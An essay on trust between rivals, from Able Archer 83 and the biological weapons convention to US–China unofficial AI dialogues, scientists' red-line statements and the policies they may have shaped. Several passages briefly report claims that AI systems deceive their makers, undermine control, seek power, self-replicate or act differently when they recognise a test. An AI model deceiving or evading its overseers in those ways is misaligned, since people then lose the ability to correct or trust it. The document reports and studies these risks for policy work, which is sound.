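In November 1983, NATO officers rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Two months earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

The case that the 1983 war scare was real relies heavily on a secret 1990 review by the American president's intelligence advisory board. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published it in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a twelve-year effort to get it released. The board found that Soviet forces had flown more than 36 intelligence flights, grounded other aircraft for a week and moved nuclear weapons to their units by helicopter. It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried. In 2021 the National Security Archive reported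 the release of a further account by Leonard Perroots, an American air force general who chose not to raise the alert level in response to the Soviet activity. Perroots described a Soviet air army preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, using Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak records, that the Soviet leadership was never alarmed. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters when it met on 15 November. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes. A Soviet project to detect preparations for a surprise attack was still at the research stage, and the KGB and its allies did not finish the project's list of warning signs until 1986.

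The two cases are partly about different people. The board had good intelligence about military units, while Miles has better evidence about the men who would have ordered an attack. Some commanders may have prepared for the worst while the Politburo paid little attention. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, still rejected the idea of a war scare after Perroots's account came out. But neither side can be sure, because important records remain secret, as Nate Jones (2017) points out in *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed*.

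Dialogue contributed little to the peaceful outcome in either account. If Miles is right, the Soviet bloc stayed calm largely because it could check what NATO was doing. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and the Soviets monitored the communications NATO would have used to order a nuclear strike. If the board is right, the peaceful outcome depended on Perroots's instinct. A week after the exercise, President Reagan wrote in his diary that someone ought to tell the Soviets that nobody in Washington intended to attack them.

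### A ban that nobody could check

The biological weapons convention of 1972 had no comparable way to check compliance. Britain had proposed a ban that covered research and allowed inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text, according to the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

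Moscow then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Satellites were little help, because a laboratory that makes weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, judged that American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value".

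The lack of inspection also made it less reassuring to the Soviet Union when the United States gave up its biological weapons. Nixon had renounced them in 1969, and by 1972 the United States had destroyed its stockpile. This sacrifice should have been credible evidence of American intentions, but Soviet officials wrongly believed that the Americans were still developing an anthrax weapon. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this belief may have led Moscow to expand its own anthrax programme massively.

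Members of the convention held review conferences in 1980 and 1986, but the Soviet programme continued. Even after a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed details of the programme, officials in Moscow decided to keep concealing it, according to the History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for four years and had met Reagan at four summits.

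### Did Reagan and Gorbachev trust each other first?

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985, Reykjavik in 1986, Washington in 1987 and Moscow in 1988. These summits are the best-known evidence that meetings can build trust between enemies.

On one reading, personal trust came first. In Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev talked privately and then declared jointly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". At Reykjavik they nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but failed because Reagan refused Gorbachev's demand to restrict Star Wars. Even so, each had seen how much the other was prepared to give up. Four months later Gorbachev dropped that demand as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, which he might not have done if he had expected Reagan to exploit the concession. This fits Holmes and Wheeler's view that the summits created a bond.

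On the other reading, inspections and Soviet concessions created the trust. In September 1986, before Reykjavik, Moscow accepted foreign inspections of military exercises on its territory. Under the medium-range missile treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country also stationed inspectors permanently outside a missile plant in the other. In May 1988 Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan. Only then, on a visit to Moscow, did Reagan say that calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire" belonged to another era. Kydd's theory of costly signals predicts this order of events, because a government planning aggression would have avoided most of these steps.

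Inspections and concessions explain better than personal warmth why the American government came to rely on Soviet restraint. The warmth at Reykjavik produced no treaty, and the treaty that followed a year later contained the strictest inspections the two countries had ever accepted. Reagan's trust did not pass automatically to George Bush. Bush had been vice-president through all four summits, but after becoming president in 1989, he spent months reviewing whether Gorbachev's changes were real.

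The meetings may have contributed to Gorbachev's concessions. A weak economy gave him a strong reason to cut military spending, but he would have seen cuts as dangerous if he expected Washington to take advantage of them. Talking to Reagan could have reduced that fear. Even then, the two sides relied on each other only as far as inspections allowed, and inspectors outside a missile factory could not learn anything about work on anthrax weapons.

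### Why some channels lasted

| | Remit | Who met | Regular contact | Could each side check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline** | Urgent messages | Leaders, in writing | Daily tests of the line | Sometimes | Clarified some events in 1967; also carried a threat |
| **Incidents at Sea** | Conduct of ships and aircraft | Naval officers | Yearly reviews | Yes, crews saw what happened | Fewer incidents; reviews survived the end of détente |
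| **Standing Consultative Commission** | Compliance with arms treaties | Diplomats and military experts | Usually twice a year | Mostly, by satellite | Settled minor disputes but not the radar |
| **Summits of the 1970s** | Weapons, trade and regional conflicts | Leaders | Irregular | In part | Détente collapsed |
| **Biological weapons convention** | A whole class of weapons | Diplomats | Occasional conferences | No | The secret Soviet programme grew |

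The channels that lasted had narrow tasks, so officials could keep working on them while their leaders quarrelled about Afghanistan. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) find that modest, clearly defined agreements to give notice of missile launches have also lasted. Regular reviews gave officials a place to raise complaints, and naval officers could recognise dangerous seamanship whatever their politics. But a review needs facts, and conferences on the biological weapons convention could not expose a programme that nobody outside it could inspect.

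These features tend to occur together, and a handful of cases can't show which of them mattered most. Governments may also keep narrow channels open because such channels take little effort to maintain. The Standing Consultative Commission had all of these features and still could not settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute, so they were not enough by themselves.

In 1998 the United States and China signed a maritime agreement that dealt with much the same problem as Incidents at Sea but worked less well. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. Griffiths blames weak arrangements. The crews had no agreed radio frequencies or codes, and the Americans could not understand the Chinese pilot's hand signals. Afterwards, the two militaries had no tradition of reviewing incidents frankly.

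Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 agreement for the Pentagon, thinks the problem was political. The American and Soviet navies both wanted freedom to operate on the high seas, but China objected to American surveillance in a wide zone off its coast. Much of the harassment of American ships there also came from civilian vessels, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. Griffiths's remedies might have prevented the collision, but they could not have settled whether the American plane should have been there.

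## Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI since 2019

American and Chinese experts began meeting about military AI in 2019 and soon found that they had no shared vocabulary. They spent years defining terms. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University jointly run the best-documented series of meetings, and the resulting glossaries are its main published product.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

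In July 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at a conference in Beijing. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalls in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about a dialogue. The first round took place that October. Fu led the early rounds with John Allen, Brookings' president and a former commander of NATO forces in Afghanistan. According to the South China Morning Post, they discussed which targets and data should be off limits to AI weapons, and how humans should oversee such weapons.

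Chris Meserole, who helped start the series for Brookings, feared an AI arms race. He believed that rules on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and spread from there, and he hoped rules on AI could do the same.

The teams met about twice a year, in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video, and had held 14 rounds by February 2026. Recent rounds have had 30 to 40 participants. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, now leads the American team. An interim report by Tsinghua CISS (2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels from the military's National Defense University, and notes that a few important members prefer not to be identified. Companies sometimes take part. Michael Sellitto of the American AI company Anthropic spoke at the June 2024 round in Bali, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the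 Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos. Meserole thinks the most valuable ones described how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that the Chinese don't know about these failures and will rush unsafe weapons into service, they have a reason to cut corners on their own testing. A Chinese memo that describes the failures accurately weakens that reason, though a government can understand a danger and still decide to run the risk. Meserole believes the memos helped to answer people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready.

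The teams also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, began with short written scenarios about weapons that fired by accident, AI-generated disinformation, and AI in a nuclear crisis. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Later, when the teams met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side. The Chinese team also wrote scenarios, and the choice of subjects showed Schneider which dangers worried each country's team most. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, mention scenarios about autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and about large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

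Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert who played these games, remembers that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone insisted on keeping humans in charge. That is encouraging, but Schneider designed the games around accidents that neither side wanted, so they provide little evidence of what the same people would advise if an accident gave their own country an advantage.

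### Two glossaries

The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the Americans proposed 42. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared definitions their own governments had published and did not try to write shared ones. The "consensus on 25 terms" that Xiao and Zhu report therefore does not mean that the teams agreed on 25 definitions. In 2024 each team published its own glossary.

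In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese entry for "weapons" divides them into offensive and defensive weapons, while the American entry does not. A reader who knows this will be less surprised when a Chinese official justifies a new system by calling it defensive.

Under the American definition in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), a risk is "catastrophic" if it would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Twenty per cent of Americans is nearly 70 million people, so an accident that killed ten million would not qualify on deaths alone. If the two governments promised to warn each other about "catastrophic" AI incidents, their officials would first need to agree on what the word means.

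The glossaries are unofficial, and either government can ignore them. The teams still disagree about some basic terms, including how an autonomous weapon differs from an intelligent one. Dong Ting, who works on the Chinese glossary, thinks such disagreements are useful because they show where the two sides see risks differently. Her example is "meaningful human control", which both sides use but interpret through their own technology and military culture. Xiao was encouraged that the five official nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of work. The AI teams were faster, but they avoided the hardest part, which is writing joint definitions.

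Members of both delegations also wrote papers on governing military AI, which Brookings published with Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

### Trust between experts

Xiao said in 2025 that the dialogue had met its original aims and built "mutual understanding and the trust among our experts". She also said that tension between the governments had limited its progress, and that each new set of American sanctions made meetings harder. Meserole also describes high trust within the group despite low trust around it, which he credits to private sessions and shared dinners.

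Edelman said in July 2026 that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. This doesn't contradict Xiao, because he was talking about governments and she was talking about experts. Martin found the same gap between governments and experts in the Pugwash evidence. Ryan Hass, who interviewed Edelman for the Brookings podcast, added that progress had been "very jagged", with rounds that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances.

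A discussion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking, shows what participants can learn from each other. Hass had the impression that his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical about AGI than the Americans. Dong attributed this partly to a Chinese philosophical tradition that holds that people build up knowledge through experience, and partly to investors who want quick returns. Lu said he personally didn't expect current methods to lead to AGI. Xiao then pointed out that Chinese scientists disagree fiercely about this and that some strongly believe AGI is coming. An American who left before she spoke might have told Washington that China was not taking AGI seriously.

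Lu also explained why he would rather discuss the technical safety of AI than how states should behave. In negotiations over cyberspace, governments had agreed on responsible behaviour but couldn't verify it, so they accused each other of breaking the rules.

Chinese organisers know that people doubt the value of unofficial dialogues. In May 2026, Xiao hosted a Tsinghua CISS podcast, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026), with a segment titled "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?"

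### The other series

The May 2024 meeting in Thailand was part of a series that the organisation INHR runs with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The participants began with definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been "talking past each other" until they wrote their definitions down. For example, the Americans wrote "system" where the Chinese used a word that translates as "platform".

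The meetings have not always been friendly. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that a weapon should be 75% safe. The Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25% risk of an accident. According to an American in the group who spoke anonymously, he replied by asking what harm that would do: "One dead American?" He may have been joking. If he was serious, the Americans learned something important about him, but not necessarily about Chinese policy.

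The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, brought together eight American and 16 Chinese participants from business, universities and think tanks. Unlike the Brookings group, they published a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). They recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also asked for a high-level dialogue between leading AI companies and safety experts on loss of control, and for methods of testing AI that would work in both countries.

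Some of that consensus hides disagreement. The delegates noted that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a promise to cooperate on *anquan* may mean different things in Beijing and Washington. They also agreed that both governments should preserve and increase unofficial dialogues, though people who attend such dialogues are likely to support them.

The Asia Society, based in New York, holds a track 1.5 dialogue with the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party. According to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026), the series began in 2023 and covers trade and political trust as well as AI. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) reports that about 40 people attended the third round on 25 August 2026, including Chinese officials and American business figures. Both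 reports come from Chinese state media and praise the series, but neither shows that either government adopted anything from it.

Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also organises a US–China dialogue, with a $100,000 grant through Founders Pledge. Matt Sheehan, who co-directs Carnegie's work on Chinese AI, says in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that the best near-term result of contacts between the two countries may be something "short of cooperation". He suggests that technical experts compare how they test for loss of control and how they deal with AI systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. Neither government would have to restrain its own AI programme in return.

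### Has agreement widened?

Brookings reported in spring 2024 that both teams in its dialogue accepted that AI weapons should follow international law, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also agreed that humans should oversee such weapons and must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Since then, the teams have turned towards dangers that could arise without a war between the two countries. In February 2025 they exchanged 20 terms about AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). That November in Dubai, they discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, according to Tsinghua CISS's account of the 13th round (2025). In Munich three months later, they discussed the tiers again, along with misuse by groups other than governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS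 Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). At both meetings they were still clarifying what "loss of control" meant.

The list of subjects has grown, but agreement on military AI seems not to have advanced since 2024. Sun Chenghao, a participant in the dialogue, recommends nearly as slow a pace. In a collection of Chinese essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, he advises both countries to build on principles they already share and not to rush into detailed military talks. He would like unofficial dialogues to consider whether the principle of human control should cover other strategic weapons as well as nuclear ones.

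Work on military AI in INHR's series became narrower and more practical. Two published texts closely match the stages that Shanahan described. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's draft *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems* came out of two years of consultation on general principles and limits. Nearly two more years of discussion led to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which covers only how to test weapons that contain AI. A testing standard is more useful to an engineer than a principle, but an American still can't check whether a Chinese laboratory follows the standard, and neither text binds a government.

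### Did the dialogues prepare the nuclear statement?

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. Shanahan believes that years of unofficial talks made the agreement possible, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Kahl makes a weaker claim, noting with pride that the presidents had endorsed a principle the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on.

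Shanahan is right only if the experts agreed before the governments did, someone took the idea to Chinese officials, and those officials accepted something they would otherwise have refused.

Brookings announced the experts' shared understanding about seven months before Lima, so by its account the experts agreed first. Two Chinese accounts from the same spring are less clear. Tsinghua's interim report lists the dialogue's achievements without mentioning nuclear weapons, and Xiao and Zhu write only that experts stressed the role of humans in managing crises. The Chinese team may have thought the subject too sensitive to publish, or may have considered the point less important than the Americans did.

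The idea also had a way to reach both governments. Xiao and Zhu write that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. People outside the two governments would need those reports, or testimony from a Chinese negotiator, to know whether the nuclear principle reached Chinese officials before they began to negotiate over it.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser and the American official best placed to explain the statement, gives a different account. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) says the governments took more than a year to negotiate it, so they must have started by autumn 2023, before Brookings announced that its experts agreed. Washington also publicly pressed China in May 2024, according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*. Sullivan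 calls unofficial dialogues valuable but does not say they contributed to the statement. However, he has reasons to credit official diplomacy and may not have known what Chinese officials had read.

Beijing may also have agreed because the promise required little of it, as hardly any leader wants to give a machine control over nuclear weapons. Sullivan disagrees, arguing that China had to take a different position from its partner Russia, which had opposed similar language at international meetings. The timing may also explain the agreement, since Biden was about to leave office and Xi used the same meeting to say that he wanted to work with the incoming Trump administration.

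The case that unofficial talks gave leaders the idea is weaker here than for Pugwash's black boxes, a specific device that Khrushchev took up within three months. The principle that humans should control nuclear weapons is so general that Xi could have heard it from many people. The dialogues probably made the principle more familiar to some Chinese experts and may have made the negotiations easier, but the evidence doesn't support Shanahan's claim that the agreement was "only possible" because of them.

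Even a proven link would not show that either country can rely on the other. The statement is nonbinding (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Winter 2026 Bulletin*). Sullivan points out that counting algorithms is much harder than counting missiles. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would still have to decide which uses are acceptable.

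There is better evidence that unofficial dialogues helped to restore contact between the two militaries. China cut off military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran was then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. She told NPR that the Americans used unofficial dialogues to float ideas about the level and subjects of new talks, then took them into official negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks in November 2023. Beran's account is first-hand and connects the dialogues to official negotiations, which is one of the links missing in the nuclear case. She is about to lead the National Committee, which runs such dialogues, and the talks might have resumed anyway. But her account is specific, and other officials could confirm or deny it.

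### The nuclear dialogues as a comparison

Unofficial talks can lose funding when they don't lead to official ones, as happened with US–China dialogues on nuclear weapons. According to CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on these dialogues over 15 years. The agency stopped funding them in 2019, partly because Americans were frustrated that Beijing still refused to begin an official dialogue.

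The experts kept some contact without Pentagon funding. About a dozen from each country met by video in September 2020 to review what the talks had achieved. The Pacific Forum later revived its own series with help from a $200,000 grant through Founders Pledge. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations continued a separate annual security dialogue, which reached its fifteenth round in October 2025, according to its *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*.

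China agreed to official talks on AI within five years of the first Brookings round, but 15 years of unofficial nuclear talks had not persuaded it to begin official ones. The methods are unlikely to explain the difference, because the two sets of dialogues used similar ones and involved some of the same Chinese organisations, including the arms control association. A better explanation is that China had a smaller nuclear arsenal and deliberately kept its plans vague, so it had more to lose from openness. Santoro still thinks the nuclear talks were worthwhile for the United States, because China publishes so little about its nuclear forces that even guarded conversations were informative.

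Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in a dialogue on economics and AI, told NPR that unofficial talks need some backing from both governments. He said the talks can "buy time" but can't replace leadership.

### Costs and funders

Fourteen rounds of the Brookings dialogue would have cost $1.4 million to $4.2 million at Founders Pledge's usual figure of $100,000 to $300,000 a session, or somewhat less because the teams held some of them by video. The Pentagon spent an average of about $330,000 a year on nuclear dialogues.

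| Dialogue | Known funders | Known amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Berggruen Institute, Minderoo Foundation, Founders Pledge | $100,000 through Founders Pledge |
| INHR | Founders Pledge | €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks |
| Carnegie China | Founders Pledge | $100,000 |
| Nuclear dialogues | Defense Threat Reduction Agency until 2019; later Founders Pledge | About $5 million over 15 years; later $200,000 |

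Founders Pledge prefers funding from neutral countries with no stake in the outcome, so that neither side suspects an attempt at influence. Such funding is hard to find. Minderoo is from Australia, an American ally, and its founder, Andrew Forrest, has a cause of his own. When he introduced the Brookings event in 2025, he urged everyone to adopt the slogan "no harm to citizens" for military AI.

### Answering the critics

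Critics say that Chinese delegates only repeat their government's position, and many do in formal sessions. The memos and games were partly attempts to get round this. Lu gave a personal view of AGI, and Xiao said openly that Chinese experts are divided about it, which suggests that Chinese participants can speak for themselves on some subjects. They are more careful about the military. When a journalist asked the Brookings panel in 2025 how the two countries' uses of military AI differed, nobody answered at first. Schneider eventually said that the United States had published its policies and that she was still waiting for China to do the same.

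The dialogues also attract spies. One person told Founders Pledge that some are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Their presence does little harm if the Americans want Beijing to hear what they are saying. The greater danger is that intelligence officers could plant false information. Founders Pledge recommends that organisers question participants after each session and compare what people heard in different dialogues, but it admits that this is difficult because organisers rarely coordinate.

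The risk of leaking know-how depends on the subject. Most of the American glossary comes from published government documents, so it reveals little. Sessions on AI and biological weapons are riskier, though organisers can rule out some topics beforehand. The exchanges that Sheehan wants would be harder to police, because engineers who explain how to contain or test an advanced AI system may also reveal how it works. Founders Pledge notes that some safety techniques also make AI more useful. Governments may therefore be most reluctant to allow the most valuable conversations about safety.

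The same people also keep meeting. Xiao helped start the Brookings dialogue, joined the National Committee's in October 2025, and spoke alongside Edelman at a United Nations conference in 2026. Familiarity makes frank conversation easier, but a dozen reports to Washington may all rely on a few well-connected Chinese experts. On the American side, Founders Pledge thinks some dialogues lean slightly liberal and suggests inviting more conservatives, who could keep the work going under Republican presidents. Tsinghua has somewhat widened its circle by building a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, many of whom contribute without attending every round.

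The most serious criticism is that organisers judge their own success. Kahl, Xiao and Shanahan all helped run or took part in the dialogues they praise, and Founders Pledge funds some of them, though it warns that self-promotion makes such claims hard to evaluate. Funders could ask outsiders to test the glossaries, for example, which would cost far less than another round of talks. The outsiders could give American officials several Chinese statements about military AI, let half of them read the Chinese glossary first, and ask Chinese experts which group understood the statements better.

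## Scientists' dialogues and industry-hosted forums

Most participants in the think-tank dialogues study security or used to work in government. Since October 2023, computer scientists have held their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang was once president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises the series and takes no money from AI companies, according to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

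### Five statements

Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a joint statement.

| Meeting | Main requests | Signers include |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Register powerful models, audit their developers, shut down systems that cross red lines, spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | The four founders; the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Prohibit AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Geoffrey Hinton; Fu Ying; the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI; ByteDance's head of research |
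| Venice, September 2024 | Create an international body for AI safety authorities, make developers show that their systems won't cross the red lines, fund research on verification | Sam Bowman of Anthropic; Zhipu's chief scientist; a Singaporean official; the chair of a European standards committee |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Require safety tests and monitoring, agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, develop AI that is safe by design | Bowman; a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun; two staff of CAICT, a Chinese state think tank |
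| London, April 2026 | Test models before release, delay dangerous ones, share information about cyber threats, screen orders for synthetic DNA | The four founders |

The later statements develop ideas from the earlier ones. In the Oxford statement, the scientists asked governments to define red lines and shut down any AI system that crossed them, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They did not list the red lines until five months later, in Beijing.

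In Venice they worked out how governments might enforce the list, and Gardels reproduces their plan in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Governments would set "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the design makes harm unlikely. Governments could then block further training or release until independent experts approved the case.

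This continuity was possible partly because the same people kept coming back. Bengio, Russell and Yao signed all five statements. Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, as did Fu Ying of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories of the Shanghai statement, 21 of whom had signed an earlier one.

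The statements are weaker evidence that the meetings changed anyone's mind. Organisers choose whom to invite, and several regular participants had publicly warned about advanced AI before the first meeting. A signature also shows only what someone will accept in a joint text. Zhang, for example, signed a call at Oxford for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety but, according to Concordia AI, suggested 10% at a forum in Shanghai in 2024.

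The tone did change in 2025. Earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, but the Shanghai statement said that some existing AI systems were already able, and tended, to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. New experiments on deception by AI systems probably explain the change, since the statement is based on them. The scientists might have reached the same view without meeting, by reading each other's papers.

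The London statement dealt with more immediate dangers. It warned that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states, and that biological misuse was "not far behind". It asked the United States and China in particular to recognise a common threat from terrorists and criminals, which requires a shared interest but little trust.

One of its requests would be expensive for Chinese companies. The scientists say that delaying release is especially important for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, so a developer can't recall them (full text in Tsinghua University's Chinese-language announcement, 2026). China's leading companies release many of their best models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed ones. Yao and Zhang signed the request anyway, which is better evidence of sincere concern than another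 general warning would be. But neither of them decides what Chinese companies release. In July 2026 Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open model that one testing platform ranked third in the world, according to Caixin Global (2026).

### Did the red lines reach policy?

The scientists had access to Chinese officials. On the second day in Beijing they presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That is the organisers' account, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. In July 2025 Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the official summary does not say which risks they discussed.

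The closest match to the red lines is a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025. It sets red lines and early warnings for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research that runs out of control. Most of these were on the Beijing list. Two of the laboratory's researchers also signed the Venice statement, the laboratory helped host the Shanghai dialogue, and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement there.

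However, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed both warning lines and red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting. According to the Venice statement, its thresholds build on "responsible scaling policies", voluntary company rules that tie safeguards to what a model can do. The Beijing list may well have influenced which red lines the laboratory chose, but Western companies are at least as likely a source for the method.

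The dialogues had less influence on Chinese companies' voluntary commitments. Seventeen companies signed the first version in December 2024, and 22 had signed by July 2025. The commitments include setting up safety teams and testing models, but Concordia AI's summary of them includes no red lines. Two staff members of CAICT, which promotes the commitments, signed the Shanghai statement. But a revised version of the commitments came out only days after the Shanghai meeting, too soon for the meeting to have influenced it much.

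Chinese leaders also had other sources of advice. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, had signed none of the first four statements, but he warned in July that self-improving AI systems could escape human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that Beijing backed a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes probably mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. If so, international meetings may have influenced Beijing by giving it discussions to join, without convincing it of the danger from AI.

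Similar wording can misleadingly suggest influence. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reads this as echoing what Bengio and others had told the UN Security Council the day before. But the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had made the same point in Shanghai more than a year earlier.

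On 2 June 2026, six weeks after the London meeting, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. This resembles the pre-release testing that the scientists in London had requested. But they wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", while the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already had testing agreements with the American government since 2024.

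In May 2026, a month after the London meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks the United States was offering China would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. This timing is more suggestive of influence, but Bessent and the scientists were probably both reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company had held it back from the public.

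Europe's AI Act could not have drawn on the Beijing red lines, because European negotiators settled its main terms in December 2023, three months before the scientists wrote the red lines. The Venice statement could have influenced later technical standards through Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed it and chaired the European committee responsible for AI standards, but his signature doesn't show that any standard changed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements, so at least some people in international organisations had read them.

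Governments have not yet agreed on red lines. Hinton and individual staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking the Security Council for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons as a first step.

### What companies add

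Staff of Western AI companies met Chinese experts before the first scientists' dialogue. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent staff to two private meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings with the knowledge of American, British and Chinese officials. The big Chinese AI companies did not take part, so most of the Chinese participants, unlike the Western ones, could not speak as employees of companies that build AI systems.

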